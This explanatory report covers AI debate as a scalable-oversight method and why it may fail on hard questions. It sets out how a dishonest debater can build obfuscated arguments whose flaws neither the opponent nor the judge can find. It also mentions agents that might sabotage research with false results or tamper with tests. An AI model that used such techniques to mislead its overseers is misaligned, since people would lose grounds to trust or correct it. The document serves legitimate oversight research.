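# AI debate that helps on checkable tasks but fails on hard ones

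## How debate between AI systems works, and which questions a judge can check

AI debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and is usually less capable than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because training by human feedback lets people reward good behaviour only where they can recognise it. Researchers class debate as a form of scalable oversight, the set of methods for supervising a system more capable than its overseer.

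The 2018 paper ranks tasks by what a human supervisor can still do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. A person could never perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. In still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so somebody has to point them out. That criticism may contain a flaw of its own, which somebody else has to point out, and so on. Debate gives the job of finding these flaws to two opponents.

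### The game

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Debate is zero-sum, so neither debater benefits from letting the other's mistake pass.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The scheme rests on the hope that this is true, though they add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, a system trained for long enough to win debates should gradually become more truthful, because its lies keep losing.

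Their best example is counting prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but counting all the primes below some enormous number that way would take far too long. A debate avoids this problem, as a small version with the numbers 0 to 15 shows. That range has six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are seven.

Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are six. She has to split her claim in half, so she says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The judge can see that four and three make seven, but since the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too. The other debater, Bob, picks 8 to 15. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks 12 to 15. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice,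 who now has to name her prime, names 15. The judge, who has only had to check small sums so far, divides 15 by 3 and awards the debate to Bob. If Alice had started with six, she could have split her claim truthfully each time, and Bob would have had no false half to pick.

Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a trillion numbers takes about forty rounds and still ends with the judge testing one number. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

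All of this depends on Bob knowing in every round which half is false, and the judge can't help him. Irving and colleagues can assume he knows because, in this part of their paper, they allow the debaters unlimited computing power.

Ordinary questions do not divide so neatly, but the paper sketches a debate that narrows in the same way on the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A hasty judge would have ruled for whoever spoke last at each turn, so the debate has to continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of dispute rather than comparing beaches, temperatures and air fares, and a debater who abandons that line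 ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses.

### A training method

Debate is proposed as a way to train AI systems, rather than as a procedure to run each time someone asks one a question. Irving and colleagues write that after training it is enough to stop at the opening answers, since the arguments exist to produce the reward. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a single debate gives little reason to believe the winner, because a win is evidence only if the loser was raising the relevant criticisms. Long training against a well-matched opponent, usually a copy of the same model, is supposed to ensure that the loser does.

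In most recent experiments, one side, the *proposer*, answers the question and the other, the *critic*, attacks the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both parts on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a smaller model that stays unchanged during training, reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the proposer should win. If six votes go to the proposer, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

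In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the proposer's first response is kept at deployment. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts. They say the method can succeed even if the critic lies, because its only goal is a correct and well-behaved proposer. This is more modest than the hope in 2018 that both debaters would end up telling the truth.

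Researchers also run debates between models that have had no such training, to see whether the arguments help a judge at the moment of decision. This approach, called "debate without training" here, takes fewer resources. With or without training, debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI tries to convince a judge that asks questions (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*). If debate does better, the most likely reason is the opponent, which consultancy lacks.

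### What the judge can check

How much an opponent can add depends on the question.

The judge could check some questions alone with reasonable effort. For example, a person can tell whether a robot landed a backflip by watching it. A critic might save the judge time or catch something the judge missed, but the judge could manage without one.

The judge can settle other questions only because a debater points to the right step. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics so unfamiliar that the judge knows hardly any of the terms. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, roughly "this object is the left adjoint of that one, left adjoints are unique, therefore this object is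 unique". A person with basic mathematics can see that the inference is sound without knowing what a left adjoint is. Alice cannot then move her objection to another lemma, because she has committed herself to the location of the *first* mistake.

People may not be good at checking logic full of words they don't understand, and a debater might be able to slip a hidden flaw past its opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested current models on code and logic tasks without training them for debate, found that debate beat consultancy only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the pairings that showed no gain, the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken.

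On some questions, even the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. The honest debater defends an answer it has good reason to believe, while the dishonest debater defends one it knows or suspects is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers but don't reveal which ones. A dishonest debater can deny that it is such a product by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number.

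The dishonest debater has split a false claim into halves, as Alice had to do with her primes. Bob could beat Alice by counting the primes in each half, but here the honest debater has no such method, so the debate never reaches a step where the judge can catch the lie. Barnes and Christiano call this kind of argument *obfuscated*, meaning a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few bad steps that neither debater can locate. They don't believe RSA-2048 would cause this problem in a real debate, since the honest side could probably persuade the judge that testing a number is far easier than factoring it. They use it as a simplistic example of a problem they had met in less tidy subjects.

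One of those subjects was school physics. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had people who understood a set of physics puzzles debate them in front of judges who did not. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, the bubble weighs next to nothing, and the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice had taken up in the water. Barnes and Christiano later reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build a dishonest argument that nobody could distinguish from an honest one for every physics question they had been studying. They reported this even though a competent debater seems able to reduce a question like the ice cube puzzle to a step any attentive person can check. So whether a judge can settle a question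 with a debater's help depends on what the dishonest side can construct as well as on the subject.

### Answer keys

An *answer key* is a reference answer or an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, that settles whether an answer is right without a judge. Whether a question has a key is separate from whether a judge can check its answer. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems all have reference answers, but when the judge model tried to solve the problems itself, it got about two thirds of them right. The problems it could not solve can still be marked by comparing final answers, which requires no understanding of the mathematics. Conversely, someone can check a one-paragraph summary by reading it next to the page it summarises, even though no key exists.

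"Checkable" can mean that an answer key exists or that the judge could verify the answer alone, and confusing the two leads to bad arguments about debate. Any experiment that reports how often debate produced right answers needs a key to count them. Kenton and colleagues kept theirs out of the debate training and used it only to measure the results. They explain that if developers had keys for the tasks that matter, they would train on them directly and skip the judge. The study includes one such run, using reinforcement learning with rewards based on the key, as an approximate upper limit for what debate might reach.

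Even a good answer key can miss part of what a task requires. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, which should write maintainable code that passes the tests without tampering with them. They call tasks with an automatic check "crisp" and the rest "fuzzy", and consider nearly every real task partly fuzzy.

### The thesis

The thesis is that training by debate improves answers to questions that the judge could have checked alone or that an answer key could have settled, but fails on questions where the honest debater cannot find the flaw in the opposing argument. Other questions fall in between, because a judge can settle them once a debater has pointed to the right step. How many questions are of this kind is disputed.

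Barnes and Christiano think that debate may let people verify arguments too large for anyone to check unaided, though perhaps only if those arguments are small relative to the computation used in training. But they also believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough to verify this way.

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues hope that debaters facing a question too hard for them will say so and persuade the judge that their ignorance is justified. They consider that outcome fine, but warn that it could be disastrous if a debater instead misled the judge and won.

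If the thesis is right, debate makes AI systems more useful without making them safe. Here, *useful* means that the proposer is right more often, and *safe* means that people have grounds to trust answers nobody can check. Bowman (2023) had safety in this sense in mind in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on Anthropic's debate research, when he described the goal as correct answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, with human supervision as the source of trust.

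In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) set out what an AI company would have to show before trusting an AI agent because of its debate training. Their example is an agent that does research inside the company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company would have to show that the agent has become good at the debate game, that being good at the game implies being mostly honest, that the honesty will last through deployment, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for all this, though they are hopeful about better techniques. Higher marks on a mathematics test are some evidence that the agent is good at the game. They are much weaker evidence that being good at the game implies honesty on questions without an answer key,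 and this is the inference that should fail if this report's thesis is right.

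## The view that debate fails on the questions where it is needed

The case against debate starts from a 2018 proof that first made people hopeful about it. Irving and colleagues proved that a simple judge could settle an enormous range of questions by watching two perfect debaters, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In December 2020, after more than a year of debates between people, Barnes and Christiano concluded that the judge can't settle most of those questions when the honest debater's computing power is limited.

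### What a judge could settle in theory

Computer scientists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They treat a method as practical if its running time is *polynomial*, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time form the class P. If a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, the problem belongs to NP. Sudoku on very large grids is in NP because a finished grid is easy to check, even if it was hard to find.

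Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and ask what it can settle as the debate gets longer. The program can settle the problems in P on its own, and those in NP if an AI system gives it a solution to check. If an opponent can then reply once, the program can settle questions of the form "Does Alice have a move that beats every reply Bob could make?", which most researchers believe go beyond NP. Each further round adds another move to the question. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the program can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

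PSPACE is a very large class of problems that includes finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on turns, counting the primes below an astronomically large number, and running a simulation for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of each step stays short. Amateurs can't work out perfect play in Go, but they can watch a game between two perfect players, check that both followed the rules and count the score.

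The proof starts from the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a chain of alternating choices: there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z*, and so on, for which the judge says yes. In the debate, Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. If the true answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob can win whatever Alice does. The judge reads one line of argument from a vast tree of possible ones, and that line is evidence about the whole tree only because each player chose the best branch at every turn.

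Choosing the best branch may take more computing power than anyone will ever have. According to Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the original framework assumes an honest debater that can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They took it to suggest that the AI's ability, rather than its judge's, might limit what debate could achieve.

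Barnes and Christiano did not expect unlimited debaters either. They hoped that a trained model would have clever concepts that might make an argument manageable even if it would be impossibly long in ordinary language. The debaters could then explain only the parts the judge needed to see. This hope is reasonable, and people can test something like it on each other, because experts also have concepts that laypeople lack.

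### Physics debates between people

Barnes and colleagues ran debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They reasoned that if no set of debate rules lets laypeople get honest answers from human experts, nobody should expect debate to get honest answers from a superhuman model. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means.

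They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. This is a stricter test than asking whether debate beats some baseline on average, as an ordinary study would. They chose it because, according to the theory, the honest side has a systematic advantage, and such an advantage ought to be obvious.

The first judges of unstructured debates were online crowdworkers, who tended to rush, but the debates still did not work reliably when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, ask one in return, or keep returning to the most persuasive part of the case. The judge lost track of which objections had been answered.

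More structured rules dealt with much of this. Each debater stated a few short claims and attached objections to the opponent's claims. One disputed objection then became the whole subject of the next round. The judge decided the debate on the final round, by which point the disagreement was small. Barnes and Christiano later added a score penalty for choosing where the debate goes next. An honest debater who knows of a real mistake can take this small penalty several times and regain the points when the debate reaches the mistake, while a debater who is only stalling loses points without regaining them.

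However, smaller claims were easier to misread. In the puzzle about ice with an air bubble in it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the water spills over. "The iceberg" might mean the ice and the air together, in which case the displacement stays the same, or just the ice, in which case the displacement increases but the water need not spill. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step correct.

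Barnes and colleagues answered this with *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question the copy. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it cannot adjust its meaning in response. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater can identify which step to attack. If they aren't, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the researchers devised substitutes for human debates, such as questioning a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long proofs.

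Other repairs were also rules against particular tricks. For example, a debater who claims to be 99.99% sure when the honest figure is 98% will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on how accurate their probabilities were, instead of just on who won.

These rules left one problem unsolved. It came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, ignoring friction, both jets had to reach the same distance, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe had more pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly certain that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument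 stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

A judge might well have preferred the point about perpetual motion. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have to weigh one whole argument against another, and they doubted that people could do this in subjects they do not understand. Narrowing the debate was meant to spare the judge that task.

### Building an argument that nobody can fault

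Barnes and Christiano worked out a general method for producing such arguments. It is clearest in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone in the debate can tell. The debater then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement whose truth is unknown. Now there are four claims, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them. The honest debater would have to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach it.

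In the looser version for ordinary language, the dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest person would say. The debater asserts it and argues that it supports the answer, then repeats the procedure on the sub-claim. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false answer easy to defend.

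Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with pointing out years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. They claim only one new observation, that people arguing in plain language can often create such a situation on purpose, in a form that is hard to tell from honest argument. If so, a model could learn to do it too, and the problem would not be limited to unusual cases in mathematics.

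The evidence for this observation is thin. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The researchers had written some of these arguments and judged from reading them that a practised debater could get good at producing them. She said they had not robustly shown this by experiment or established it in a way that should convince others. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Barnes was still pessimistic. In mechanics she could sometimes tell that an argument looked fishy, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and a human judge of a superhuman debater would usually be in that second position.

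### What the judge sees

The RSA-2048 example shows why a judge has trouble telling the two sides apart. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater says a standard test shows that the number is a product of smaller ones. To prove the test is reliable, the debater claims that some lemma is true and that the test is reliable if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factor below X and none above X.

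Taken literally, the dishonest debater's first move is easy to answer. Cryptographers made RSA-2048 by multiplying two primes, one below its square root and the other above it, so the honest debater can always name a half that is false. But if the dishonest debater then splits the range below the square root at a point where the smaller prime is equally likely to lie on either side, the honest debater has to guess. Someone who could reliably name the correct side would find the prime after about a thousand splits, and the security of the RSA cipher depends on nobody being able to do that.

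The honest debater makes about a thousand guesses and ends with a number that does not divide RSA-2048. The judge does the division and finds that the dishonest debater was right about that number.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it contains a mistake that is hard to find because the proof is long. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error they cannot locate. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. Even a hundred checks will nearly always give the same result for both.

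Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since the proof for the primality test is fairly short. If the dishonest debater doesn't point to a mistake in it, the judge could treat that as evidence that there isn't one. People might also learn to recognise and ban arguments of this kind.

They worry more about subjects where honest arguments are also long. When they wrote out honest arguments for the physics puzzles, less than half of an argument already contained about 30 separate claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a claim at the bottom of the argument before favouring the honest side, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. Honest arguments grow this long because experts think with shortcuts. A physicist may see at once that an approach is right, but has to defend that intuition or do without it to persuade a layperson.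 The judge therefore cannot reject an argument just because it differs from how the debater reached the answer, since an honest debater's argument often does too.

A reader suggested under the 2020 post that the honest debater could turn the debate to this suspicion and argue that the opponent's case looks built to hide a flaw. One of the two researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step. But the reason for suspicion may be something the judge has no way to check, such as having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy.

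### How often random checks find a flaw

When neither debater knows where the flaw is, checking steps at random is about the best anyone can do. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the judge can check only 100. The chance of finding the flaw is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. If 100 of the steps are wrong instead, each check has a 99% chance of missing, and the chance that all 100 miss is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The judge therefore finds at least one flaw about 63% of the time.

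More checks help greatly when the argument has 100 flaws but hardly at all when it has only one. With 100 flaws, about 460 checks are enough to find one 99% of the time. Finding a single flaw as reliably takes 9,900 checks, which is nearly the whole argument.

Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can reliably check only arguments that are small or robust. An argument is small if random checking would find even a single flaw. It is robust if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Anyone defending a false conclusion then needs many flawed steps, and random checks will find one. An average of 10,000 measurements is robust because a few bad readings barely change it, unlike a chain of 10,000 deductions in which each step depends on the last.

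The prime-counting debate fails for the same reason when Bob is an ordinary computer. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting game of this type. Suppose the range runs up to about a trillion, and both debaters can count exactly only in ranges of about a million and have to estimate anything larger. Alice overstates the total by 100. Each time she splits a range, she follows her estimates and spreads the excess evenly, so neither half looks worse than the other, and Bob has to guess which to challenge. The full range contains about a million small ranges, and if the estimates are good, only about 100 of those will have an error. Bob therefore ends up at a false claim in about one in 10,000 debates, whereas with unlimited computing power he would always win.

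### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano describe the damage in terms of the 2018 theorem. They write that if the debaters themselves have only polynomial time, the conclusions one can trust shrink to those in a complexity class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who can compute anything, gives Arthur a written proof. Arthur, who has polynomial time and can toss coins, checks it once. Merlin has no opponent, and there are no further rounds.

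A debater with polynomial time can write out only an argument of polynomial length. If the argument fits within that limit, a checker can check all of it. If it doesn't, neither debater has examined all of it, and the honest debater can find a flaw only by luck or through an insight that points to it. The theorem for debaters with unlimited computation covered arguments of exponential length because those debaters could always find the flaw.

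Complexity theorists widely conjecture that the coin tosses make no fundamental difference and that MA is the same class as NP. In the 2018 paper, NP corresponds to a judge checking a solution from a single AI, with no opponent. The analogy is rough, as it was when used to support debate, and Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that complaining about complexity classes might seem academic. They raise the issue because they think the same limit caused serious trouble in the debates between people.

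A reader proposed a solution in a comment on their post. Before the debate, each debater would write a complete argument in language the judge understands, and the other could then quote any contradictory or unsupported passage. One of the two researchers replied that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debate in practice, but that it was limited to arguments short enough to write down.

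Barnes and Christiano make a similar remark about the RSA example, writing that nobody needs a complicated debate if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both debaters can write out their whole proofs, and a checker, a model trained to imitate a human judge, can search them for flaws. The thesis follows from this. If a debate's verdict is trustworthy, a checker could have reached it without the debate. But when an argument is too big for the checker, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a flaw in it, so the judge learns little from a win. Debate could still save effort and improve answers within the checker's range, but it would give no assurance outside it.

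### Knowledge without a written argument

Barnes and Christiano argue that the questions outside that range are important, which makes the thesis matter more. They wanted a method for getting a model to reveal everything it knows. For example, a model that recommends a plan because it expects a certain effect should also tell people about that effect. Barnes gave Filan the case of a model whose plan would give the model a great deal of power. In a debate, a second copy of the model would be expected to point this out and support the accusation in a way people could follow.

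But the second copy may know what the plan will do the way an experienced doctor knows that a patient is seriously ill. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson, at the same level of confidence, by steps the layperson could verify. A trained model might have even more knowledge of this kind, because training strengthens heuristics that work well across the training data, and the model comes to rely on them.

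Barnes told Filan how a debater would have to defend such a heuristic. The debater would give a figure for how well it had worked on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge either one. This would repeat on smaller and smaller subsets, down to individual examples. But the model has no record of how the heuristic did on each example, because an efficient learner discards that information. In her view, debate therefore needs to be combined with another method that checks what a model has absorbed from data. She said that Christiano had some ideas for one.

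This is probably the strongest part of the case, because an honest debater with only an intuition to offer struggles against any opponent, whereas only a skilful dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument.

### How far the result goes

Barnes and Christiano say that an argument may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, not that people must be able to check the answer without debate. Their limit could allow very long arguments. A person who spent one second on each step of a ten-million-step argument would need almost four months without sleep, but a model imitating that person could check it all. So if "checkable" means checkable by a person, debate could still be useful on many questions that aren't checkable. Their result supports the view that debate fails where it is needed only if "checkable" also includes anything a machine could check step by step.

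The result also requires several conditions to hold at once. The model must have concepts that let it answer the question quickly, and a dishonest debater must be able to build an argument whose flaw those concepts don't help to find. Either every argument that people could follow must be too unwieldy for the model to search for errors, or the model must be unable to convince the judge that it would have found an error if there were one. Nobody has measured how often these conditions hold together. Models might also never learn the dishonest strategy in training, although that is harder to count on because a general recipe for it exists.

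The conclusion also covers only the debate rules known in 2020. Barnes and Christiano suggest looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, and later researchers have tried to do so. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe the problem as a dishonest strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest side to solve an intractable problem, and they propose a protocol that avoids it under certain assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from 2025, says that an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument is no better than a random guesser, and calls changing debate to avoid this an area of active research.

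### A judge who lacks the concepts

Even when the honest debater knows where the flaw is, the judge may not have the concepts to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues also raised this objection themselves. In their example of the thousand-page proof, a judge who had never heard of left adjoints could still check an inference about them, because the inference followed a formal rule. But much human reasoning uses complex concepts that nobody can reduce to rules. Some arguments may also depend on methods that people do not yet have. A judge who did not understand probability, for example, could not tell whether a debater had combined several weak pieces of evidence correctly, and might be impossible to persuade that the method was sound.

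One reply is that the judge never has to understand the whole subject. For example, a judge who has never heard of bacteria might have to decide whether surgeons should wash their hands. The honest debater says that living things too small to see cause infection, and the other debater denies that such things exist. They narrow the dispute until they disagree about something simple, such as whether boiled, sealed broth will still be clear in a month. After looking at the flask, the judge still knows very little biology but has good reason to think that one debater was wrong, provided that debater's opponent attacked the weakest point.

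A more ambitious version of the reply is that a person with enough time could understand any concept the AI has. If so, some argument, however enormous, connects the concept to things the person can verify, and a debate can follow one path through it. Irving and colleagues similarly suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capacity is practically the only limit, but they leave open whether people are above it.

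These replies simplify the judge's task by making the argument longer. A debater who cannot use the word "bacteria" has to present the thousands of observations it summarizes, and a longer argument gives a dishonest debater more places to hide a flaw. The honest debater may know that bacteria cause infection and still not know which of the opponent's thousand claims about flasks, fevers and hospital wards is false. Answering the objection about concepts can therefore bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Developers could try to keep the gap small by having each generation of trusted systems help judge the next. Experiments with language-model judges bear on how much the size of the gap matters.

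People also worry that a simple falsehood will beat a complicated truth. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because the honest side only has to find one thing the falsehood implies and show that it isn't so. It can do this without teaching the judge the complicated truth.

That takes time, however, and a dishonest debater can use it up. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models a debate as a game in which the two sides take turns revealing facts about the world. On some questions the honest side has to reveal many facts to establish its answer, while the other side only has to avoid revealing them. Rules that force a debater to name a specific defect would reduce this disadvantage, but stalling is harder to prevent. In the model, the dishonest side can raise an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, and the honest side has to spend a round explaining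 it away. The dishonest side can then raise another, or choose problems that take several rounds each. Ten problems that take five rounds each would use up a forty-round debate before the honest side could return to the question, leaving the judge with a first impression.

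## The view that better rules can keep the honest debater ahead

Since Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020, a small group of theorists, many of them at Google DeepMind, has looked for rules that let an honest debater win without unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a bound showing that it is enough for the judge to inspect about 43 bits, even for a calculation that takes a trillion logic gates. Limiting the honest debater's work is harder, because the debater has to know which bits the judge should inspect.

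### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less.

In the simplest version, which is close to a reader's suggestion under Barnes and Christiano's post, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all, which takes him about as long as it took Alice to write them. The RSA-2048 trick no longer works, because to argue this way that the number has no factors, Alice would have to write a line for every possible divisor, and no computer could write that many lines.

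In the formal model, human judgement is a black box that anyone can question, but nobody can see how it reaches an answer. The main theorem covers any question whose answer a person could verify by reading an argument of polynomial length, provided Alice can produce it. On such a question, the honest debater can win with work roughly proportional to the argument's length, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the argument is.

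People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen also gives a version with probabilities. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, she states how likely a person is to say it has a clear methodological flaw. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them say the study has such a flaw.

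This version also assumes that small errors in the probabilities do not add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen measures this with a number K. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the final chance of a "yes" moves by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, and in a long argument where every step matters, K can be so large that the debate saves the judge no work. Even with K equal to 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million human judgements on a single disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, and nobody proposes to run the protocol with that many judgements.

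Doubly-efficient debate saves labour by having a person check only one step of an argument. A company could use it to train a model on questions that would each take a person months of reading to check. This goes well beyond questions that a judge could check alone with reasonable effort. But, as Brown-Cohen acknowledges, it still covers only arguments that a person could have checked by reading them in full.

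This leaves out two kinds of hard question. In the first, a powerful system may reach an answer quickly through a computation that leaves no steps a person could follow, as with the trained intuitions that worried Barnes. In the second, a readable argument may exist but be too long to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later showed how demanding this requirement is with the example of an AI system that writes software. It would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The original form of debate let the two sides skip this documentation and examine one disputed line.

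### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to recover the zooming in with *prover-estimator debate*, which they published in 2025 and revised in July 2026. Alice, the prover, again splits her claim into sub-claims. In earlier versions of debate Bob then had to pick the false one. Now he is the estimator, and he only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice has to show where his figures are wrong. A debate goes like this:

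1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is. Alice gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they hang together. He may say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
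4. Bob's new figures imply some probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from the figure he gave before and Alice called the direction correctly, she wins the difference from him. If she called it wrongly, she pays him the difference.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's figure for that sub-claim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new figures.

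The stakes rise from round to round, so a Bob who lies early and gets caught late loses more than he gained.

Bob is like a bookmaker, who doesn't need to know which horse will win as long as nobody can profit by betting against the odds he sets.

The RSA-2048 example shows how this helps. Alice claims the number is prime. Bob runs a quick test, sees it isn't, and gives her claim a probability of zero. A number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Alice therefore splits that range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false. Suppose she has chosen the parts so that, as far as either debater can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them.

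Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. His figures still imply that RSA-2048 is certainly not prime, which agrees with the zero he gave at the start, so Alice wins nothing for inconsistency. She now has to bet against one of the 90% figures. If she says it is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1, but wrong one time in ten and lose 0.9, so on average she makes nothing.

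Alice can keep splitting, but Bob's figure for each smaller part moves closer to 100%. At the end, the judge tests whether one number divides RSA-2048 and finds that it doesn't. Under the 2018 rules, that result would have won Alice the debate. Here, Bob had already said that the number almost certainly wouldn't divide RSA-2048, so she gains almost nothing. If she had admitted at the start that RSA-2048 isn't prime, Bob would have agreed and she would have collected the opening reward.

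Bob's ignorance is easy to express as probabilities in this example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities exist in general. They start with even odds on everything. Whenever Alice can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities to remove the difference she detected, and they show that after a limited number of adjustments she can no longer tell them apart. The resulting Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice.

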